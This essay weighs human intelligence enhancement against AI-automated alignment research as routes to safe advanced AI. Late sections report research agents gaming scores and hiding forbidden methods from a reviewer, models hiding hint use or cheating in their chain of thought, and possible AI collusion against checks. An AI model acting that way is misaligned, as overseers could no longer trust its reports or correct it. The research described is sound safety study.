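Most of Neuralink's figures come from the company itself. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's publications, reports typing speeds of up to 40 words a minute and no serious harm attributed to the device. Some of the first patient's electrode threads slipped out of place. After the company changed its methods, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. Neuralink is also testing speech decoding in a study that plans to enroll six people, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *VOICE*.

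For cursor control, researchers usually give speed in bits per second. If a person selects squares on a grid of *N* squares, a common formula is

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits a second in October 2026. On a grid of 900 squares, where each correct choice counts for about 9.8 bits, that would be a little more than one correct choice a second. By the company's figures, people with working hands average 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse. Card's participant managed 2.9, but his electrodes were in the speech area, and Łysoń (2026) warns against comparing such scores between laboratories in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*.

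Other companies are at earlier stages or make different trade-offs. Synchron passes its electrodes into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull but gives a much coarser signal. Ten people had received its device by 2025, and they use it mainly to select items on a screen. Paradromics has implanted the first participant in its long-term study and will follow her for six years. It advertises more than 200 bits a second, a score its hardware achieved on the company's own benchmark, but no patient has communicated at that speed. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, launched in January 2026 as a research laboratory with about $250 million and no device ready for patients. It hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes.

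In research that needed no surgery, Meta recorded the brain activity of nine healthy volunteers for ten hours each as they typed in a scanner, then trained a model to work out their sentences from the recordings. Because the volunteers were typing, the method gave the computer no information that it couldn't get from the keyboard.

### What an implant for thinking would need

A brain implant that lets someone move a cursor faster doesn't naturally lead to better reasoning. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen argues that the basic difficulty with connecting a computer to a brain is that programmers don't know what the computer should do with the signals. A calculator in the head would save a few seconds over one on a desk, but slow arithmetic isn't the main obstacle in most hard problems.

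He thinks connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue would be more promising, because neurons can already make use of one another. Electrodes could link distant regions of one brain, or the brains of two people. He guesses that linking regions would take more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem solving, while current implants offer fewer than 10,000. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, so it would need roughly three tenfold increases, each of which he expects to take perhaps several years. Linking two people might need about a hundredth as many connections, though he doubts it would greatly improve their philosophical thinking.

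He begins his case for more wiring by noting that long-distance nerve fibres fill about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's. Wiring generally takes up a larger share of larger mammalian brains, though, which weakens this evidence. The comparison doesn't show that a person with extra connections would be more intelligent.

Electrodes also damage the tissue they enter. Benson-Tilsen says current ones kill more neurons than they record, which would be intolerable with a million electrodes. A patent granted to Neuralink in November 2026 describes one way to avoid this damage. Surgeons would lay laboratory-grown neurons on the brain's surface and let them grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read signals from the new cells, and light would send signals to them, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). A patent doesn't require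 proof that the idea works in people, and it would be hard to control which connections the new cells made.

### The case for merging

Kurzweil, Musk and Altman all see a closer link between people and computers as a way to avoid being left behind, but their reasons differ.

Kurzweil thinks people will connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He compares this to the growth of the neocortex in our ancestors, which made language and art possible. He accepts that the artificial part will eventually do most of the thinking. He would still consider the result human, because it grows out of human minds and continues our long history of extending ourselves with tools.

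Musk's argument is about bandwidth, the amount of information a person and a computer can exchange each second. He has said that for a very fast AI, talking with a human would be like talking to a tree, and that a faster link would keep the AI's actions tied to human wishes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he suggested that implants might reach a megabit a second in five years. The record of 11.32 bits a second would have to double about every two months to reach that speed by August 2029.

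In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, Altman wrote that he expected conflict if humans and superhuman machines became two species that both wanted to be dominant. He thought merging was probably the best outcome available. Merging could mean anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot, and he believed phones had already begun the process.

### Does a faster link keep people in control?

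The bandwidth argument assumes that people have much more to communicate than they can type or say. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister dispute this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They estimated how much information people convey in tasks such as typing, speaking and playing video games, and found that it rarely exceeds about ten bits a second, even though the senses take in vastly more. If thought is equally slow, people would use almost none of the capacity of a megabit link. The estimate counts only information expressed in behaviour, so it could miss images or feelings that people can't easily put into words. But nobody has shown that transmitting these would help a person supervise a machine.

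A more basic objection is that even a perfect link would not shorten the time a person needs to think. Suppose an AI needs one second to make a decision, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge it and ten to type an answer. An implant that removed the typing would cut the total from 41 seconds to 31, while removing the person would cut it to one. Any company or army under pressure to act quickly would therefore gain far more by leaving the person out than by providing an implant. If the AI's judgement were also better, the person would add errors as well as delay.

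In the 2000s, a person working with a chess program could beat the same program playing alone. Programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little or nothing.

Supporters of merging can reply that the human's job is to decide what is worth doing. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, paraphrases the writer David Brin's version of this idea, in which computers serve as an extra layer of brain while the organic part supplies desires and goals. The arrangement has a precedent in the brain, where fairly simple drives such as hunger direct a much more sophisticated cortex. However, those drives and the cortex evolved together, while developers would build and train the artificial layer separately. The person would need some way to know that it was pursuing their goals and not merely appearing to. This is the alignment problem, so merging would work only if somebody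 had largely solved it.

An implant that sends signals into the brain could make the problem worse, because the machine could influence what the person wants. Some patients who receive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease become manic or start gambling, and they often recover when doctors adjust the settings. A person whose desires had changed in this way might sincerely say they were in full control.

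In 1993, Vinge hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI. By 2010, he attributed the idea of a "safe and comforting path" to enthusiasts, who reason that someone growing steadily more intelligent might find the Singularity as easy to follow as earlier technological revolutions. He replied that abrupt, extreme amplification would not be especially safe, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded". He added that it could happen gradually, but did not promise that it would then be safe. Gradual change would at least give people time to notice mistakes, but competition with fast-improving AI would push them towards abrupt change.

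### Drugs, gene therapy and new cells

Drugs are the easiest adult method to test and have done little so far. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and her colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers three stimulants that students take to study, then asked them to solve hard problems about fitting the most valuable items into a bag. The volunteers worked harder on the drugs, but the quality of their effort fell and they solved no more of the problems. Benson-Tilsen is more interested in signalling molecules that might restore a childlike ability to learn in adults, although he says he hasn't looked into them enough to know whether the idea makes sense.

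Gene therapy would put variants linked to higher intelligence into an adult's brain cells. A gene editor would have to reach billions of cells without damaging their DNA, and many of the relevant genes act before adulthood. Benson-Tilsen gives two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, as an optimistic upper limit on the gain, but no experiment in people supports a figure that high.

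Surgeons could also transplant new neurons. In small trials published in 2025, researchers placed laboratory-grown cells in the brains of people with Parkinson's disease. Those cells mainly had to release a missing chemical, whereas cells meant to improve reasoning would have to join the right circuits. Benson-Tilsen imagines transplanting more than 100 million neurons. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion, so 100 million is less than 1% of the total.

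He has three main reasons to expect all this to take decades. First, geneticists can learn from the natural differences among millions of people, but nobody has comparable data on adults with altered brains, and animals are a poor guide because no test of their intelligence translates well to ours. Second, experiments would be slow because a volunteer might need months or years to develop new ways of thinking, and the results would be harder to interpret because practice alone improves test scores. Third, adult brains are less adaptable than children's. They have lost many of the connections they had in childhood, and the developmental processes that compensate for small disturbances in a growing brain have stopped.

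These are good reasons to doubt that adult methods will be quick, but they don't show how long the work will take. If each experiment took two years and researchers needed ten in a row, the work would take twenty years, about as long as a childhood. Running many experiments at once might reduce the number of rounds, which is why Benson-Tilsen thinks a very large programme would have some hope. Such a programme would also need many healthy volunteers willing to risk brain surgery for an uncertain gain, whereas a paralysed person who agrees to an implant may regain the ability to speak.

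## Would more intelligent people make advanced AI safer?

More intelligent people would make advanced AI safer only if their intelligence helped more with controlling AI than with building it. That is plausible if governments have already stopped AI development for decades. While companies and countries are still racing to build AI, enhancement could just as easily make it more dangerous, because it would probably speed up the invention of new AI methods at least as much as safety research, and much more than lawmaking.

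### Stop, enhance, then solve

The best-known plan for using human enhancement to reduce the dangers of AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their plan has three steps.

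In *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the whole world first has to ban advanced AI development for a long time. Biologists would then raise the intelligence of some researchers to a step or two above Einstein or von Neumann. Yudkowsky and Soares call this modest, and it is compared with a superintelligence, but perhaps nobody alive today is that intelligent. Finally, many enhanced researchers would spend years or decades on alignment. They would have to learn to build a superintelligence deliberately, whereas today's developers "grow" AI by training networks whose workings nobody fully understands.

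In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the same site, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people are not yet intelligent enough for their confidence in an alignment solution to be good evidence that it works, though neither thinks alignment is unsolvable. Alchemists were sure they were close to making gold, and it took centuries of failure to correct them. A failed attempt at an aligned superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it. But Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, so some people can reach a correct theory without many rounds of failure. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that researchers beyond Einstein's level would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect an idea to work only when it did.

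Einstein is an awkward example, because he also spent about thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. More generally, Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reported in 2013 that the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side has little connection with intelligence. Their evidence comes from people within the ordinary range of intelligence, so it doesn't show how someone well above that range would reason. But it doesn't support the idea that a higher IQ automatically brings better self-criticism.

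Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhancement cannot work alongside AI development. They think that even if weaker AI systems helped biologists produce researchers well past Einstein's level, those researchers probably couldn't solve alignment during an arms race. They say enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. They also call it "very uncertain" whether enhancement would work after a halt, and recommend it as one of several approaches that deserve more money. People who dislike enhancement can still join them in calling for a ban. But the ban would have to be followed by something like enhancement, because governments can't keep monitoring AI development forever, as Yudkowsky and Soares accept on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website.

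### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen shares their pessimism about unaided humans. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he spent seven years at MIRI before concluding that neither he nor anyone else was intelligent enough to solve alignment. *HIA and X-risk part 1* gives his reasons for expecting enhancement to help. HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk, here the risk that AGI destroys humanity. His shortest argument adapts a test from moral philosophy.

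Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, asked whether a medically safe and affordable way of raising intelligence would have good long-term consequences. Many people think the consequences would be bad, but most of them would also object to lowering everyone's intelligence. If both changes would make things worse, human intelligence must already be at a local optimum, a value better than those just above and below it. A quantity that can vary continuously has few such values, so it would be surprising if humanity happened to be at one. Bostrom and Ord therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who rejects both changes. If such a person can't explain why the present level is best, there is reason to suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

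They had experimental evidence that this bias is common. In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable, more expensive one.

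A critic can meet the burden of proof, and Bostrom and Ord examined four ways of doing so:

- Evolution may already have found the best level, as Algernon's law suggests. They reply that evolution favoured reproduction over welfare.
- The change may be too disruptive. They reply that the disruption would happen once, while the benefits would last.
- The results may be too uncertain. They reply that surprises can be good, and that intelligence also helps people deal with other threats.
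- Some philosophers hold that we have no duty to create better-off people, only to benefit people who will exist anyway. They reply that a more capable generation would benefit people who already exist.

Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test, partly to address the objection that enhancement would be disruptive. Suppose a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and everyone takes a gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they have ever been. It would be absurd to add more poison to keep intelligence where it was. If the rise is welcome then, they argue, it should also be welcome without any poisoning.

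Benson-Tilsen gives a three-line version of the test, which he calls a proof but concedes is not one. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one for reducing it, so raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk.

The first line is the weakest, because a person who thinks AGI is by far the greatest danger could reply that a less intelligent humanity would be safer, since it would take much longer to invent AGI. That person passes the reversal test because they believe a change in one direction would lower the risk. They needn't want anyone to become less intelligent, which would be terrible for other reasons. Bostrom and Ord avoided this difficulty by asking about the overall consequences, whereas Benson-Tilsen asks about a single danger that human ingenuity creates.

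Bostrom and Ord note that their test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Their reply about disruption is also less reassuring here, because a one-off disruption is tolerable only if society survives it, and a political crisis over enhancement could be fatal if it came while governments were trying to control AGI. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* objects more generally that failing to put a reason for the status quo into words doesn't show that keeping it is a mistake. Bostrom and Ord could largely agree, since they claim only to have found grounds for suspicion.

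### Why good outcomes might need more intelligence

Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that helping usually takes more understanding than harming. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do next. Similarly, he thinks it is much easier to make a powerful AI that wreaks havoc than one that benefits people. If good outcomes require more ideas than bad outcomes do, extra intelligence should help more with the good ones.

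He adds that an aligned AGI has to work the first time, while people who are only trying to build AGI can fail any number of times and learn from each failure. Success on a single attempt depends more on theory and foresight, which he expects intelligence to improve. This reasoning shows that safety needs more thought than AI development does, but not that it will get enough. If alignment takes a hundred new ideas and AGI takes five, a modest increase in the supply of ideas may produce the five needed for AGI long before the hundred needed for alignment.

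Benson-Tilsen also argues that enhancement could weaken the case for building AGI by supplying some of the benefits people want from it. The extra wealth from enhancement could also pay for closer monitoring of AI research. So far, investors haven't treated the two technologies as substitutes. Mother Jones lists Sam Altman, Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen, Brian Armstrong and Vitalik Buterin among the backers of companies that aim to improve children genetically, and all of them have also invested heavily in AI.

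His last argument is that most people who lead AI research don't want to die, so they would stop if they saw the danger clearly, and more intelligent leaders would find it easier to see. Leaders would also find it harder to dismiss warnings if many people who were obviously more capable than they were, and better informed about AI, agreed that nobody should build AGI. Benson-Tilsen admits that even very intelligent people can talk themselves into convenient beliefs, but thinks this becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete. The argument assumes he is right about the danger. If AGI is less deadly than he believes, more intelligent researchers might see that too and carry on.

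A commenter on the sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, offered some evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view. Millions of people have an IQ above 145, but almost none of them work on the dangers of AI, even now that everyone has heard of it. The commenter concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic judgement, and that enhancement might therefore create problems faster than it solved them. But to know whether intelligence matters, we would also need to know what share of everyone else works on AI risk. If one in 10,000 people above 145 did and only one in ten million of the rest did, the connection would be very strong, even though almost nobody in either group worked on it. Benson-Tilsen called the commenter's point a good question. He still expects enhancement to be valuable, but thinks the worry makes it more important to influence other traits, for example through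 good parenting.

### How enhancement could raise the risk

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen looks for reasons his work might be harmful. He says he doesn't believe all of them, but that some give him pause. He assumes that enhancement would be available to everyone, because restricting it to people of good character would be impractical and unfair. Enhancement for everyone is harder to defend than what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, which is a selected team working inside a carefully designed institution.

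He divides AI research into "Red" and "Blue". Red research scales up methods that already work, using huge training runs. Blue research looks for new principles, often with little more than conversation and an ordinary computer. At any given time, Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion, but Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run. Governments can detect the large data centres used for Red research by their chips and electricity use, but they would struggle to detect a few mathematicians doing Blue research.

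Blue research also depends most on difficult ideas, so very intelligent people would speed it up most. Benson-Tilsen suspects it would also attract them, because it is technical, ambitious and full of puzzles. This is a problem for the ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose, since enforcing it at data centres would leave much of this research untouched. If enhanced theorists found a way to reach AGI with a hundredth of the computing power, inspectors would have to find installations a hundred times smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to outlaw publishing research into more powerful AI techniques, which would slow this work but couldn't stop people from doing it in private.

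Red research would gain less directly, but the companies that do it could use their money and prestige to recruit gifted people early. Benson-Tilsen notes that large numbers of talented people have entered AI in recent years despite many public warnings. Enhanced children who grew up hearing the same warnings might make the same choice if they were offered the same salaries.

AI companies and governments might also speed up AI development in response to human enhancement. Companies might hurry for fear that enhanced people would replace them or find a way to stop them. A state that saw a rival enhancing its population and refusing to share the method might pursue AGI more urgently to avoid falling behind. With genetic methods, this extra danger could begin long before any benefit, because a rival could react as soon as it learned of the programme, but the programme wouldn't produce its first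 adult researchers for about twenty years.

Enhancement would probably help attempts to restrain AI much less. Lawmakers need time to understand the danger and negotiate with one another, and most people now alive would never be enhanced. Benson-Tilsen compares restraining AI to policing tax evasion and film piracy, where enforcement can fail once evaders become capable enough. Conflict over enhancement could also distract governments from AI.

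### Ideas, time, money and politics

These arguments for and against enhancement depend largely on what limits each kind of work. Intelligence helps most when people have time and money but don't know what to try, and least when they know what to do but must wait. The table shows how much it would probably help each activity, based partly on Benson-Tilsen's guesses.

| Work | What mainly limits it | Likely gain from enhancement |
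|---|---|---|
| New AI methods ("Blue" research) | difficult ideas | large |
| Bigger training runs ("Red" research) | computing power, electricity, money | smaller, unless the companies recruit heavily |
| Theory of alignment | difficult ideas, often in sequence | large, but mainly from exceptional people |
| Fixing known faults in current AI models | researchers' time, good tests | moderate |
| Laws and treaties | time, persuasion, lobbying | small |

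Benson-Tilsen thinks extra intelligence would help AI research more than alignment, even though alignment needs ideas more. AI researchers can run many experiments at once, see what works, and combine the improvements. In alignment, he says, the hardest problems will appear only in systems that don't exist yet. Progress often means learning why some class of solutions must fail, and newcomers have to absorb most of those lessons before they can contribute. The work also takes patience and a willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ tests measure poorly. Many moderately enhanced people would therefore mainly help AI research, though a few extraordinary ones might help alignment.

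This is a reason for Yudkowsky and Soares to want people beyond Einstein's level. It is also a reason to worry, because choosing among ordinary embryos would raise many people's IQs by a few points long before anyone could produce someone as intelligent as von Neumann.

### Two equal accelerations

It may seem that enhancement would be harmless if it sped up AI research and safety research by the same amount. Suppose that at today's pace AI research needs *A* more years to produce a superintelligence, and safety research needs *S* more years to learn how to align one. If enhancement multiplies their speeds by *a* and *s*, safety research finishes first when

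*S*/*s* < *A*/*a*

If AI research and safety research both go 30% faster, whichever would have finished first still does, but the gap between them shrinks from *A* − *S* to (*A* − *S*)/1.3. If AI research has 20 years left and safety research has 13, safety's lead shrinks from 7 years to 5.4. If safety research has 33 years left instead, it finishes 10 years after AI research rather than 13.

Faster thinking can change which research finishes first if part of the work can't be sped up. Suppose AI research needs 20 years, all of it thinking, and safety research needs 18, of which 8 go into passing laws and training inspectors. If people think 30% faster, AI research takes 15.4 years. Safety research takes 15.7, because only its 10 years of thinking shrink, to 7.7. Safety research would have finished two years before AI research, but now it finishes slightly after. If instead the AI companies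 must wait, for example ten years for power stations and chip factories, the same speedup helps safety.

| Years AI research needs | Years safety needs | Safety's margin before | Safety's margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 7 years ahead | 5.4 years ahead |
| 20 | 33 | 13 years behind | 10 years behind |
| 20 | 18, including 8 that can't speed up | 2 years ahead | 0.3 years behind |
| 20, including 10 that can't speed up | 21 | 1 year behind | 1.5 years ahead |

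All four rows assume that enhanced researchers start work at once, which overstates the benefit of enhancement, and that alignment and AI research speed up equally. If Benson-Tilsen is right that alignment benefits less from intelligence than AI research does, alignment might go only 15% faster while AI research went 30% faster. A two-year lead would then disappear even if every part of the safety work could speed up.

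The second row is closest to what Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen believe. In it, safety research finishes too late with or without enhancement. Enhancement shortens the delay, but that doesn't help if any delay is fatal. Enhancement also makes advanced AI arrive sooner, in about year 15 instead of year 20, so a treaty that took 18 years to negotiate would no longer arrive in time.

The same 30% becomes useful if governments freeze AI research while safety research continues, because enhancement would shorten the necessary freeze from 13 years to 10. This supports the order in which Yudkowsky and Soares put their steps, provided that the freeze also covers Blue research.

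### Letting AI do the research

A rival proposal is to use AI systems as the extra researchers. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of work, which people might have to finish very quickly. Human researchers are slow and scarce, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a model as soon as it has trained it. He thinks there is "a real shot" at automating this work safely. AI would start with experiments, whose results people can check more easily, and those experiments would help make AI trustworthy enough for the more conceptual work. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he describes a race between two feedback loops. AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI in one, and alignment research, risk evaluation and government in the other.

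The second loop has begun to work on a small scale. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to correct ten known faults in small AI models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked its score and tried again.

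The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method had covered. For each test,

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

so a model that went from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over several tests, which punishes uneven progress. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 30%, not 50%.

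For all ten faults, the best methods also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 people who had each worked in AI safety for at least a year. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people had proposed ideas for, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

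Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to the human researchers. They had up to eight hours to write down one idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without making the model significantly worse at something else. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, excluding the computers they used for training, compared with $150 for the researchers. Even with this bias, the results make it likely that AI can already do a good deal of this kind of work cheaply.

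In a further experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a slightly more capable model, Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The proposal needs each generation of AI to help align the next, and this experiment is a small example of that. But the audit covered only the ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

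Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but a few hid forbidden methods from the program that reviewed them. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from attempts in which they detected cheating. They warn that an agent that pursued high scores more aggressively could cheat in worse ways. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, because serious faults may appear only when an agent works independently for days, and each experiment would then take much longer than half an hour.

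### What nobody can check

There are tests for the ten faults, but none for whether a superintelligence is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AIs doing alignment research could lead people to a disastrous mistake even if the AIs are honest. Someone would have to combine a mass of indirect evidence into one estimate of how dangerous the next model is. People are unreliable at such judgements, and training an AI to win human approval teaches it to produce work that looks right. Its remaining errors would tend to be the ones people are worst at noticing.

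Errors that occur together are especially dangerous. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them useless, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AIs do the research than when humans do, because copies of one model have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes.

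Yudkowsky and Soares raise the more fundamental objection that an AI able to solve a problem too hard for the best human researchers would already have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous. Developers have no set of correct answers to train it on, and people couldn't tell whether its proposal was safe. Using several AIs to check one another wouldn't help, according to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because AIs intelligent enough to be useful would probably collude.

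*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, disputes the first step. On this view, agents that people could trust with year-long research tasks would be enough, even if none exceeded humanity's geniuses, because a great many working together might solve what no single one could. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this, since their agents found useful methods through hundreds of attempts, without any sign of genius. But the agents could do so because they had a test that showed after each attempt whether they had improved, and Yudkowsky and Soares say superintelligence has no such test.

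In principle, the two proposals could complement each other, with AI correcting the faults that people can measure and more intelligent people judging what the results mean. However, the AI researchers already exist and the enhanced humans do not. Enhanced researchers' work could also be hard to check. If they announced that they had solved alignment, governments and ordinary scientists might be unable to follow the proof. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that very intelligent humans share everyone else's basic concern for others, so the rest of us would have better reason to believe them than to believe a machine.

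## What dangers would enhanced people pose to everyone else?

A few people with modestly raised intelligence would probably be about as dangerous as other talented people. The danger grows if enhancement goes far beyond the normal range while only a small group can get it. That group could dominate work that depends on ability, and nobody has experience predicting what such people will do or restraining them. AI could reduce or increase the danger, depending mostly on who owns the AI.

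### Ordinary motives

Yudkowsky and Soares, who want enhanced researchers to solve alignment, don't expect the researchers' values to be a major obstacle. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, they argue that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, so other people could understand them. They also argue that the researchers would need only enough intelligence to design a safe superintelligence, so they wouldn't have to keep their values intact while their minds grew millions of times larger.

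They accept that people might reasonably fear a power grab, especially by a group whose job is to build superintelligence. They think the problem is manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

These conditions suit adults better than embryos. Nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic, and its genes are fixed long before their effects appear. An institution could wait for enhanced children to grow up and then recruit only the kindest. But the people it turned down would be just as intelligent, and they could go to work for an army or an AI company.

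Beren Millidge, whose timeline for enhancement is discussed earlier, thinks the danger comes from ordinary human motives. People want power and status, intelligent sociopaths can plan betrayals while behaving well in public, and wealth and power tend to corrupt. Psychologists estimate that about 1% of adults meet strict criteria for psychopathy. At that rate, a team of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one psychopath, and Millidge's 10 million enhanced births a year would include about 100,000. Existing societies cope with a similar proportion, partly because psychopaths live among people of similar ability who can catch them. That would be true of enhanced psychopaths only if many other people were enhanced too.

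### Millidge's comparison with AI

Millidge makes six comparisons between enhanced people and AI, and concludes that enhanced people would be harder to align. He argues that if developers can't align machines they can inspect, pause and copy, they have no hope of aligning people.

Developers know an AI's learning algorithm, its training data and the rewards it received, but they can't tell from these what goals it ended up with. Everyone has a lifetime's experience of how humans behave, even though neuroscientists don't know how the brain learns. That experience is a good guide to someone with an IQ of 150, but a much poorer one to someone far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

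Selecting embryos for kindness as well as intelligence would require knowing how genes affect personality, and current genetic scores predict personality poorly. Each experiment would also take about twenty years. Developers can train many small AI models in different ways and compare them within weeks, so Millidge is right that research on AI values can go faster.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it without affecting the model. Reading a person's thoughts takes electrodes or a scanner, which the person will notice, and no existing method could uncover a complicated plot.

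AI keeps this advantage only if its written reasoning stays honest and readable. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in only about 25% of the cases where it used them. OpenAI researchers found the same year that punishing a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it. Results from CoT-Control, a 2026 test, were more encouraging. Models had to reason under restrictions, such as thinking about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, managed this 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. If models can't easily control what they write while thinking, they will struggle to hide a plan there.

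Larger models had more control, though, so the limitation may not last. Developers could also build models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words. Millidge expects researchers to decode the numbers with probes, small programs that look for particular concepts inside a model. For now, reading a model's reasoning can catch some bad behaviour but can't show that the model is harmless.

Developers control what an AI learns from, whereas children find their own sources and often reject what adults tell them. The difference is smaller than it looks, because nobody has read all the text a large model learns from. Millidge also accepts that a model trained through rewards might only appear to have learned what its developers intended.

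Developers can stop an AI, return it to an earlier saved version, or run copies of it through different tests, none of which is possible with a person. These methods work only while the developers control every copy. Once someone has stolen or published the model, they can't take it back. Millidge also notes that if developers keep retraining an AI until it stops misbehaving, they may have fixed the problem or may have taught the AI to fool their tests.

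He also raises the ethical problem of what to do if 10% of a group of enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Most people would be willing to switch off an AI that was plotting this. But governments could hardly execute the human plotters, and locking up everyone who seemed likely to join them would be a long step towards tyranny.

Researchers can change an AI's mind directly, by altering its internal numbers to weaken a concept or by training it against a particular behaviour. Rewarding or punishing a person is much cruder, and nobody can remove a single belief from a brain.

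Enhanced people would vary, whereas every copy of a well-aligned AI model is well aligned. Millidge considers this variation a disadvantage of enhanced people, but it could also protect everyone else. Suppose each separate mind has a 1% chance of being malicious. Among 1,000 enhanced people, several will almost certainly be malicious, but about 990 others can oppose them. With 1,000 copies of one AI, there is a 99% chance that none is malicious and a 1% chance that they all are. Variation increases the danger if one individual can cause a catastrophe alone, but reduces it if taking over requires most of the group to cooperate.

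Millidge's comparison shows that developers have better tools for aligning AI than for aligning enhanced people. It doesn't show that AI will end up with better values, because people may start with much better ones. He disputes this head start by arguing that morality is mainly cultural. Language models can learn it from text, and they already understand contemporary moral ideas well. But a model could understand morality without caring about it, as some con artists do. His argument is stronger against the idea that human values are safe by default. Most past societies would find today's values shocking, and enhanced people's values could drift just as far.

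The one advantage he grants enhancement is that the birth of the first strongly enhanced children would give everyone else ten to twenty years' warning.

### How far, and how many?

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a group of researchers a step or two beyond Einstein, while Millidge imagines millions of people, possibly with IQs in the 300s. Much of their disagreement comes from this difference. Familiar human motives are reassuring in a small group of researchers, but Millidge's fear that society would come to depend on enhanced people's decisions fits a population of millions.

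A rough calculation shows how the size of the gain and the number of recipients work together. Take a population with a mean IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and raise a random fraction *f* of it by *g* points. The enhanced share of everyone above 145 is

share = *f* × *P*(*Z* > (45 − *g*)/15) / [*f* × *P*(*Z* > (45 − *g*)/15) + (1 − *f*) × *P*(*Z* > 3)]

where *Z* is a standard normal variable.

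| Fraction enhanced | Gain of 5 points | Gain of 15 points | Gain of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 15% | 54% |
| 10% | 24% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 74% | 94% | 99% |

Embryo selection could already raise a child's IQ by 5 points. If 1% of children gained that much, they would make up about 3% of people with IQs above 145, and few would notice the difference. If the same 1% gained 30 points, they would outnumber everyone else above 145. If half the population gained 30 points, almost everyone above 145 would be enhanced, but enhanced people would be too common to form much of a separate elite.

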